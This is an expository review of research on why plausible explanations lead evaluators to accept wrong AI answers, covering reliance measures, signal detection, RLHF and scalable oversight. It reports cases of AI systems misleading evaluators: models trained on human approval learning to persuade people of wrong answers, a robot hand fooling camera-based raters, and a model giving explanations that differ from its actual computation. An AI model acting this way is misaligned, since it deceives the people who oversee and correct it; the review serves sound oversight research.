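# How plausible explanations lead evaluators to accept wrong answers

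## Explanations, evaluators and wrong answers

People who use AI systems often have to decide whether an answer is right without knowing the right answer. The answer usually comes with an explanation, meaning any reason given with it, whether a written justification, a highlighted phrase or a one-sided argument. A good explanation can help a person catch a mistake, but a plausible one can also lead them to accept it. Researchers have studied this problem for years in experiments with doctors, fact-checkers, students and paid online participants as evaluators, the people who judge whether an AI output is right or which of several outputs is better.

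### The disease test

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects 99% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Someone tests positive and asks a language model how likely they are to have the disease. The model answers 95%, "because the test is wrong for only 5% of healthy people".

The correct figure is about 2%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, divides the share of people who are ill and test positive by the share of all people who test positive:

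P(disease | positive) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.00099 / 0.05094 ≈ 0.019

The calculation is easier to follow with counts of people than with probabilities. Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 99 of those test positive. The other 99,900 are healthy, but 4,995 of them also test positive. So 99 of the 5,094 positive results come from people who have the disease. According to *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, a paper on teaching doctors to read test results, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995 that counts like these make Bayesian reasoning easier.

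The model's explanation is true. The test is wrong for only 5% of healthy people. But the person asking wants to know what share of the people who test positive are healthy, and that is 98%. The answer uses the 5% as if it were that share. The explanation also omits the rarity of the disease, which is the main reason the share is so high.

Many trained people make this mistake without a model's help. Arjun Manrai and collaborators at Harvard Medical School put almost the same question to 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students, leaving out the detection rate. Only 14 gave the right answer of 2%, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The most common answer was 95%, given by 27 of them, according to a passage of the paper quoted by Greenspun (2015) in *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math*. The sample was small and came from a single hospital,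 but an evaluator who would have reached 95% alone will find little wrong with a model that reaches it by the same reasoning.

### Four outcomes of a judgment

An answer is either right or wrong, and the evaluator either accepts or rejects it.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

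Someone who believes the model's 95% is overrelying, while someone who rejects a correct 2% because it sounds too low for a positive test is underrelying. Two rates describe an evaluator's behaviour over many answers. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers the evaluator accepts, and the correct acceptance rate is the share of right answers the evaluator accepts.

A single score can hide what happens in the four cells. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants who saw only the advice acted appropriately (followed it when right, overrode it when wrong) 61.8% of the time. Explanations raised that to 63.9%, and explanations together with separate advice for each type of input raised it to 66.9%. All three scores are below the 75% that a participant would have reached by following every piece of advice. The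 paper reports that the richer displays did not help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, an ability that has to be measured separately.

Definitions of overreliance also vary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines it broadly as accepting incorrect advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) has people answer before they see the advice, and counts overreliance only when someone abandons a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Suppose a doctor already believed the answer was 95%, and then accepts the same wrong answer from the model. This is overreliance under the broad definition but not the narrow one, since nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the AI or merely agreed with it. The narrow definition isolates the AI's influence better, but it requires the experimenter to collect a first answer.

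*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises a more basic objection to grading people by outcomes. It gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time, advised by an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, accepting the advice is sensible, even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether people defer to whichever party is more likely to be right. Their objection is fair for individual cases, since one accepted error doesn't prove bad judgment, but it has less force against an experiment that compares acceptance rates with and without an explanation. If the explanation leads people to accept more wrong answers and no more right ones, they end up less accurate.

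### True, plausible, faithful, checkable

A "good" explanation can mean at least four things. Its statements may be true. It may also be plausible or faithful, two qualities that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They define plausibility as how convincing people find the explanation, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. Finally, the explanation may let the reader check the answer, which Fok and Weld call verifiability. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps plausibility and faithfulness as separate standards and adds utility, meaning whether the explanation helps users achieve their goals. Sun applies these standards to highlighted text, written reasons, and chains of reasoning, which are the step-by-step text that a model produces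 before its final answer.

The disease-test explanation is true and plausible, and it leads to a wrong answer. Readers can't tell from the text whether it is faithful. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why. When a user asks a model to explain an answer it has already given, the model runs a further computation that starts from that answer. This computation is not guaranteed to draw on whatever produced the answer, and it might just work backwards from the answer to a plausible explanation.

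Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a harmless case of this, which researchers found by tracing the internal activity of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit exactly. When a user asks how it got 95, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. That explanation is correct arithmetic, and anyone can use it to check the sum, but it isn't what happened inside the model. In a less harmless case, the model was given a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, and sometimes claimed to have run a calculation of which the researchers found no trace. When they supplied a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

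An explanation can also be faithful without helping anyone check the answer. The full list of numerical weights in a large linear model is a perfectly faithful account of its decisions, but no human can use it to check an answer. Fok and Weld give a more everyday example, a film review that an AI has wrongly labelled positive. The AI highlights phrases from the opening, where the reviewer is impressed by the special effects and finds the theme engaging, but several sentences later the reviewer concludes that the film was terrible. The highlighted phrases may well be what drove the AI's decision, but a reader who looks only at them will accept the error. The same form of explanation does let a reader check the answer when the question is where Albert Einstein was born and the highlighted sentence, from a trusted source, states that it was Ulm.

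Their clearest case is a maze. Finding out whether a path exists from entrance to exit can take a long search, but if the AI draws one, the reader only has to check that it doesn't cross any walls. If it does cross a wall, another path may still exist. The reader also needs to know enough about the task to recognise a solution. In the disease test, a breakdown into counts of people would let many readers catch the error, but only if they understand why the sum should include healthy people who test positive.

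Jacovi and Goldberg think it can matter a great deal whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful, this may be the worst case of all. Fok and Weld reply, in effect, that for a single isolated decision, the reader needs a way to check the answer more than an understanding of how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights would help users, because the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct answers, but they would reveal nothing about how the system reasons.

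The two positions mostly suit different tasks. Someone auditing a model or predicting its behavior needs faithful explanations, while an evaluator deciding whether to accept a single answer needs a way to check that answer. A plausible explanation is not enough for either task, since a wrong answer can have one as easily as a right answer can.

### How accepted errors become training

These mistakes can also affect models, because developers use human judgments to train them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the version that became standard, using Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip they preferred. A separate reward model learned to predict their choices, and the system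 in training adjusted its behaviour to earn as much predicted reward as possible. With language models, evaluators compare written answers instead of clips.

The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training fits the scores so that they reproduce how often people choose one answer over another. For two answers A and B, in simplified form:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

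Suppose that 70% of evaluators prefer answer A, the confident 95% from the disease test, to answer B, the correct 2%. The reward model's best-fitting scores then put A ahead of B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and the next stage of training pushes the language model towards answers like A. This happens even though the reward model works as intended, since it was built to predict what people prefer.

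Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person picks at random. Random picks make a preference look weaker but don't reverse it. If everyone who pays attention prefers B, B still wins about 95% of comparisons. But a convincing explanation for a wrong answer pushes many evaluators toward the same error, so collecting more of their judgments only reinforces the wrong ranking in the reward model.

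Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sort the method's problems into those that better practice could fix and those that require something other than RLHF. They put the misleading of evaluators in the second group, because the reward tracks human approval, which can differ from quality. In one of their examples, researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, with evaluators who saw only a flat image of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same in the image as reaching for it. A language model can similarly win approval with convincing text. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on imperfect human approval taught models to persuade evaluators of wrong answers.

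Developers don't have people judge every output, because that would cost too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a fast-growing practice of using cheaper AI systems, or model judges, instead. According to the paper, these judges will probably be less accurate than careful human oversight, and usually weaker than the models they judge. A reward model trained on the judgments of misled people will repeat their errors at scale.

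### Scalable oversight

The problem gets harder as models improve, because an evaluator who knows less than the model has fewer ways to detect its errors. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents this definition alongside one from 2016, which was about making good use of limited human oversight.

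Most proposals for scalable oversight break a hard judgment into easier ones or give the evaluator AI help. In debate, for example, two advisers argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. A human, or a model standing in for one, still has to decide whether to believe an argument. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that current protocols assume a single person can judge each piece correctly, though experts may disagree even about the pieces of a vague research question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reliable oversight in the presence of systematic human error as an open research problem. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

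Bowman and colleagues also promoted sandwiching, a way to study the problem with existing models, based on a proposal by Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. In one example, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Experts take part only at the end, when they mark the results. Any experiment that counts accepted errors needs a similar setup, in which the experimenter knows the right answer and the evaluator doesn't.

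### The experiments

Psychologists have studied the general question of why giving a reason makes a claim more believable, without involving AI. In decision experiments, researchers keep an AI's advice the same and add an explanation to test whether people decide better or only agree with the AI more. Fact-checking experiments test whether a language model's written explanation helps people separate true claims from false ones. Other researchers show people a model's chain of reasoning to see whether they spot the step where it goes wrong. In clinical experiments, researchers give doctors incorrect diagnoses with explanations to test whether professional training protects them from accepting wrong answers.

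In many of these studies the wrong answers are natural errors, made while the model was trying to answer correctly. In persuasion experiments, researchers assign the model a wrong answer and tell it to argue for it, often in a set-up called consultancy, where the evaluator hears one adviser and no opponent. These experiments measure how far a determined adviser can sway evaluators, not how often evaluators accept ordinary mistakes. Training and scaling experiments test whether more capable models, or models with more training on human approval, mislead evaluators more. Experiments on prior beliefs test how much of the effect comes from explanations that agree with what the evaluator already thought.

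The remaining experiments test whether the effect of a misleading explanation can be undone. Some add an opposing debater, or a critique that points out flaws in the answer or its explanation, and measure whether accuracy recovers. Others refute the explanation outright and test whether it still affects people's later conclusions, which psychologists call continued influence.

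## Measuring whether explanations improve judgment or only raise acceptance

Explanations can make people more accurate at judging an AI's answers without improving their judgment. If most of the answers are right, accuracy rises when people accept more of them. To tell this effect apart from better judgment, an experimenter has to measure how often people accept right answers separately from how often they accept wrong ones.

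### An example with 100 answers

Suppose evaluators judge 100 answers from a model, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. When they see only the answers, they accept 56 of the right ones (a correct acceptance rate of 80%) and 12 of the wrong ones (a false acceptance rate of 40%). They correctly reject the other 18 wrong answers, so their accuracy is (56 + 18) / 100 = 74%. With explanations, they accept 63 right answers and 17 wrong ones, and their accuracy rises to (63 + 13) / 100 = 76%.

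With explanations, the evaluators accept 80 answers instead of 68, and 5 of the 12 extra acceptances are errors. The small improvement could mean that they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or only that they became easier to convince.

Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a way to tell whether explanations improve judgment or only raise acceptance. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to catch an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory assumes that each answer gives the evaluator an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers make a better impression on average, but some wrong answers look good and some right ones look doubtful. The evaluator accepts every answer whose impression is above some threshold.

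Two numbers follow from the acceptance rates:

d' = z(correct acceptance) − z(false acceptance)

c = −½ [z(correct acceptance) + z(false acceptance)]

The function z converts a proportion into the value that has that proportion of the standard normal distribution below it. This distribution is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.4) is about −0.25.

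The first number, d' ("d-prime"), measures how well the evaluator tells right answers from wrong ones (discrimination). It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the evaluator's average impression of a right answer and that of a wrong one. An evaluator who can't tell them apart has a d' of 0. The second number, c, measures the evaluator's readiness to accept answers, right or wrong (acceptance bias). It is 0 when the threshold for accepting lies midway between the two averages, and negative when the threshold is lower and the evaluator accepts more readily.

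| | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance rate | 56/70 = 80% | 63/70 = 90% |
| False acceptance rate | 12/30 = 40% | 17/30 = 57% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 76% |
| d' | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.72 |

Discrimination has hardly changed. The evaluators have lowered their threshold, and accuracy rose because most of the answers were right.

### The share of wrong answers

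The same evaluators would be less accurate with explanations than without them if the model made more mistakes. If only 50 of 100 answers were right and the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same, evaluators without explanations would accept 40 right answers and reject 30 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 70%. With explanations, they would accept 45 right answers but reject only about 22 wrong ones, and their accuracy would fall to about 67%.

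In general, if p is the share of answers that are right:

accuracy = p × correct acceptance rate + (1 − p) × (1 − false acceptance rate)

With these rates, explanations raise accuracy only when more than 62.5% of the answers are right. An experimenter could therefore report a benefit or a harm from the same behaviour, depending on the share of wrong answers in the test.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works through a more extreme case. An AI is right 70% of the time, and a person who follows half of its advice at random is right 50% of the time. With one type of explanation, the person follows only 30% of the advice, all of it correct, and so accepts no errors. With another, the person follows 90% of the advice, including every error, and the 10% they reject is correct. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases.

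Greater acceptance can improve accuracy when most answers are right. With 70% of answers right and a d' of about 1.1, accuracy is highest at a threshold of c ≈ −0.77. The explanations in the example move evaluators almost exactly there, and 76% accuracy is about the best they could reach without better discrimination. When half the answers are right, the best threshold is c = 0, and the explanations move evaluators further from it.

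The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does, a standard result that *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies to people who work with automated aids. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. On the original 100 answers, the evaluators' errors did 12 × 3 + 14 = 50 units of harm without explanations and 17 × 3 + 7 = 58 with them, so the explanations made the outcome worse even though accuracy went up.

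People are often too reluctant to accept advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculated d' and c for ten existing datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When people and the AI disagreed, people adopted its correct advice only 34% of the time and its incorrect advice 20% of the time. They were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and they also followed too little of it, given that the AI was usually right. In the hotel-review task, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so simply following the AI more often would have helped. Some participants in four of the datasets also saw explanations, but Berger and colleagues found no consistent effect on d' or c.

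### Measures based on changed answers

Acceptance rates leave out what the evaluator would have answered without the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. They count only the cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's, and they calculate two rates:

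relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to correct advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

A perfect score is 100% on both. The doctor who already believed the 95% figure counts towards neither rate.

Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, and the AI's advice was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that the explanations reduced underreliance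 without simply making people follow more advice, which would also have lowered self-reliance significantly.

They also take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which is doubtful. Without explanations, people kept their first answer about 72% of the time when it was right and about 70% of the time when it was wrong, so they seem to have stuck to it whatever the quality of the advice. If a switch counts as an acceptance, the group averages give a d' of about 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them. The explanations may have helped, but people who saw them were still poor at telling good advice from bad.

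Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance have to be read together, because when people become more willing to switch to the AI's answer in general, the first rises and the second falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only the features behind the advice, and lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an experiment with 126 people who classified images, explanations shown with confidence scores by contrast raised self-reliance and lowered AI reliance. A researcher who measured only the rate that rose could call either result an improvement.

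Switching measures miss cases in which the person and the AI initially agree. If both are wrong, an explanation might expose the shared mistake or make the person surer of it, and the measures would capture neither effect. Asking for a first answer also changes the task. People may stick to an answer they have already given, which Schemmer and colleagues suggest could explain their low rates of switching. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that many people who use AI at work never form an independent answer before they see the advice.

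### A benchmark from decision theory

The outcome of a single decision can be a poor guide to whether it was sensible, as Fok and Weld argued with their example of an almost infallible AI. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a measure that accounts for this. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, always picks whichever answer is more likely to be right, and so makes only unavoidable mistakes.

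Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 80% of the 50 routine cases and 20% of the 50 unusual ones. Each correct decision earns one point.

- **Baseline.** Always following the AI earns 50 points, and so does never following it. The baseline is the better of these two scores, here 50.
- **Benchmark.** The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on routine cases and the person on unusual ones, and earns 80 points.
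- **Actual score.** The real person follows the AI on 40 routine and 30 unusual cases, and earns 56 points.
- **Best score at the same reliance level.** Someone who also followed the AI 70 times, but chose the cases as well as possible, would earn 68 points.

The person falls 24 points short of the benchmark for two reasons. They lose 12 points (80 − 68) by following the AI 70 times instead of the ideal 50, and another 12 (68 − 56) by following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the first reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the 30 points between baseline and benchmark, the most anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers. Both losses here are 40%.

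Separating reliance loss from discrimination loss can change what an experiment seems to show. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school admission questions, and found that people followed the AI too often but lost little by it. Most of their loss was discrimination loss, which came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations didn't significantly reduce it. In another reanalysis, of an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction came closer to the appropriate level of reliance but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI.

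The benchmark is harder to estimate than an acceptance rate. If every case is a different text, researchers don't see any case often enough to learn how likely the AI is to be right on it. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper bound, which in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the observed answers. They checked their conclusions against a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases. The method also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, so it leaves out anyone who reaches a third answer.

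In this framework, an explanation can't improve the ideal decision-maker's choices, because it only repackages information already in the case and the AI's answer. That assumption is reasonable when the explanation consists of highlighted words, but less so when a language model writes it, because the model may add a fact or source that the evaluator didn't have.

### The comparisons a study needs

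To separate the effect of an explanation from that of the answer it comes with, a study needs three conditions:

- **No AI.** Evaluators work alone. This shows how well they do without help, and whether the AI improves their decisions at all.
- **Answer alone.** Evaluators see the AI's answer without an explanation. Without this condition, nobody can tell whether the explanation or the answer changed their minds.
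- **Answer with explanation.** Evaluators see the same answers, now with explanations.

A fourth condition can test whether the content of the explanation matters. In a 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, some participants saw the AI's answer with a heatmap that coloured words at random. According to Guo and colleagues, acceptance and accuracy were both higher in this condition than when participants saw only the answer. Random colours can't help anyone detect a fake review, but the AI was right 87% of the time, so following it more often was likely to improve people's scores.

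Every condition also needs both right and wrong answers. If all the answers are wrong, an evaluator who rejects everything gets a perfect score, and a warning that makes people suspicious of every answer appears to fix overreliance. The source of the wrong answers also matters, because a model's ordinary mistakes may be less persuasive than errors it was told to defend.

Researchers often include a higher share of wrong answers than people would see in practice, to have enough to analyse. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they chose reviews on which it was right half the time. Readers who have both acceptance rates can use the formula above to estimate accuracy for a more realistic share of wrong answers. The estimate is rough, because people may adjust their threshold once they notice how often the AI is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied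 too much on a highly accurate AI and too little on a less accurate one.

Small studies can easily give misleading results. In the 100-answer example, a 95% confidence interval for the change in d' would run from about −0.8 to +0.8, even if every judgment were independent, so the near-identical values of 1.10 and 1.11 couldn't rule out a large improvement or a large decline. Small samples can also make people look better than the AI they are judging. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on 7 of 10 questions, someone who accepts 7 of its answers at random has an 18% chance of beating it.

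*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compares responses to right and wrong advice, which many studies do not. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also tested whether the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow advice depended on whether the advice was right, and found no sign that it did.

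### Trust ratings and agreement rates

Asking people how much they trust an AI is easier than testing their decisions, but trust is an attitude that often doesn't match how much people rely on the AI in practice. Someone in a hurry may follow an AI they distrust, and someone who generally trusts it may reject a particular answer. In an experiment by Sun, scores on a trust questionnaire accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the AI's advice. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations changed how often people switched to correct advice but left trust almost the same, at 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them.

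Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether explanations improve judgment, because people can trust right and wrong answers equally. In Schemmer and colleagues' data, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one (higher relative AI reliance), but less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong (lower relative self-reliance).

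Agreement rates measure behaviour, but they count acceptance of right and wrong answers together. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which participants who saw explanations followed 86% of an AI's advice. Based on their breakdown, these participants followed about 85% of the correct advice and 87% of the incorrect advice. They couldn't tell good advice from bad, although the overall rate alone might have suggested that their confidence in the system was justified.

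### What d' assumes

The signal detection measure d' assumes that evaluators' impressions of right and wrong answers follow normal curves with the same spread. If the spreads differ, a change in the threshold for accepting answers can look like a change in discrimination. Suppose impressions of right answers are 1.25 times as spread out as impressions of wrong ones. An evaluator who lowers the threshold until false acceptance rises from 40% to 57% would raise correct acceptance from 80% to only 88%. The calculated d' would fall from 1.10 to about 1.01, though the evaluator tells right from wrong exactly as well as before.

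Subtracting the false acceptance rate from the correct acceptance rate gives a simpler score, but it also relies on assumptions. In the 100-answer example, the score is 40 points without explanations and 33 with them, which suggests that discrimination got worse. However, *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, a simulation study of memory tests, warns that a change in bias can appear as a change in sensitivity with both this score and d'. It recommends d_a, a version of d' that allows for unequal spreads.

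Researchers can check the assumption of equal spreads by asking evaluators how confident they are, not only whether they accept. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, an analysis of experiments on logical arguments, describes a six-point confidence scale from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid". Each point can serve as a threshold with its own pair of acceptance rates. If the spreads are equal, d' should be about the same at every threshold, as *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* explains for a test of musical hearing.

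Pooling evaluators can also distort the result. For example, if two evaluators both have a d' of 1.1, but one is very ready to accept answers (c = −1) and the other very reluctant (c = 1), their average acceptance rates are about 63% for right answers and 37% for wrong ones, which give a d' of only 0.68. It is safer to calculate d' for each person, or to use a statistical model that allows for differences between people.

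With few answers per person, though, some people will accept all the right answers or none of the wrong ones, and z is infinite for a rate of 100% or 0%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. For an evaluator who accepts all 70 right answers, the corrected rate is 70.5/71, or 99.3%, and z is about 2.5. For one who accepts all 5 of 5, the corrected rate is 92% and z is about 1.4. Evaluators who judged different numbers of answers can therefore differ in d' because of the correction alone.

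## Psychology experiments on why explanations persuade

Long before AI systems explained their answers, psychologists studied why people are more willing to accept a claim or request when it comes with a reason. Some theories imply that people barely attend to the reason's content. Others imply that people attend to it but mistake a shallow account for real understanding, or overlook arguments they haven't heard. A more optimistic view is that people judge arguments well when they are motivated to try. Most of the experiments measured compliance, satisfaction or confidence, so they can suggest why evaluators accept wrong answers, but not how often.

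### The presence of a reason

The best-known experiment, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), took place at a copying machine in a New York university library. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to use the machine first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and others an empty reason ("because I have to make copies"), which psychologists call placebic. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

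| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small favour** | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| **Large favour** | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Ellen Langer and her co-authors thought that people were following a script in which they agree to a favour if they are given any reason. For a large favour, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. They took this as a sign that people start to think about the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them.

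The groups were very small, and one of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, Gelman (2024) calculates that the empty reason raised agreement to small favours by 33 percentage points (standard error 14). Across small and large favours together, the increase was 12.5 points (standard error 11), which could easily be chance. The evidence that the empty reason worked better for small favours than for large ones is also weak (a difference of 33 points, standard error 19).

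Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the experiment with different wording and didn't get the same result. People at the copying machine agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were apparently listening. Ellen Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than the one that made the study famous. He quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people accepted almost any statement with the general form of an explanation. But people asked for a large favour mostly refused, whatever the reason.

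Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad, and for lunch the app recommended a salad. None of the 10 people who saw no explanations chose it, compared with 4 of the 10 who saw empty explanations and 4 of the 10 who saw real ones. Two groups of 10 would differ by this much about 9% of the time by chance. The empty explanation also wasn't quite empty, because it included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". All four people in that group who picked the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have swayed them more than the reason given for it.

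A larger experiment found less support for the idea that any reason will do. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age for someone to start claiming a US Social Security pension. After each attempt, the software showed the right answer. One group also saw an empty explanation (for example, that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits), and another saw a useful one (this person will live long, so they should file later for higher monthly payments). In a test without help, people were off by an average of 2.5 years if they had seen useful explanations, 3.1 years if they had seen empty ones, and 2.9 years if they had seen none.

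The two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the software, so their ratings didn't distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports a chess experiment by the same team in which test scores were also higher with useful explanations than with empty ones. But in the pension experiment, people who saw empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who saw none, although the researchers had expected them to be. The software's answers were always right, so the experiment couldn't test whether empty explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers.

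In *The Drawback of Insight* (Pias, Akter and colleagues, 2024), about 225 people rated their agreement with an AI's labels for 60 blurred photographs, 12 of which had the wrong label. Some explanations were empty, such as "it looks like a trophy" for a trophy. The paper reports that people who were less comfortable with technology, or more prone to anxiety and low mood, agreed more with labels that had no explanation, although Shymanski and colleagues cite it as evidence that empty explanations strongly increase agreement. The analysis pooled right and wrong labels, so it can't show whether anyone got better at telling them apart.

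Model judges may react to the presence of text too. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to judge forecasts of a household's electricity use. When estimating how far off each forecast was, the models were right 41.7% of the time if they saw the data behind the forecast, and 39.2% if they also read a well-written explanation. From a separate test with empty text, the researchers concluded that the presence of an explanation made the models more confident, regardless of its content. In the forecast task, though, the explanation barely changed confidence (3.8 out of 5 without it and 3.9 with it).

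### A false sense of understanding

Explanations may also persuade because they make people feel that they understand. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, showed that this feeling can be unreliable. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study, they asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip or a can opener. People then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found it in children and in experts.

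One possible reason is that people confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it does it, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Someone who uses a zip every day can easily feel they know how it works.

These experiments measure what people think they know before they try to explain it, so they don't directly test what happens when people read someone else's explanation. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that the same confusion affects learners who watch an explanation, because they assume that following it at one level means they also understand the deeper mechanism. In the disease test, a reader who follows the model's explanation may feel they understand the result, and would discover the gap in their understanding only if they tried the calculation themselves.

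Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand other things. They had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, try to explain one of them, and rate all six again. Ratings fell both for the device people had tried to explain and for the other five. Two further experiments, in which a control group copied out a text instead of explaining anything, confirmed the effect. This is a problem for the usual account of the illusion, which is that people discover specific gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain something. Trying to explain how a zip works can't reveal gaps in what someone knows about snow, so it may simply make people feel less knowledgeable in general.

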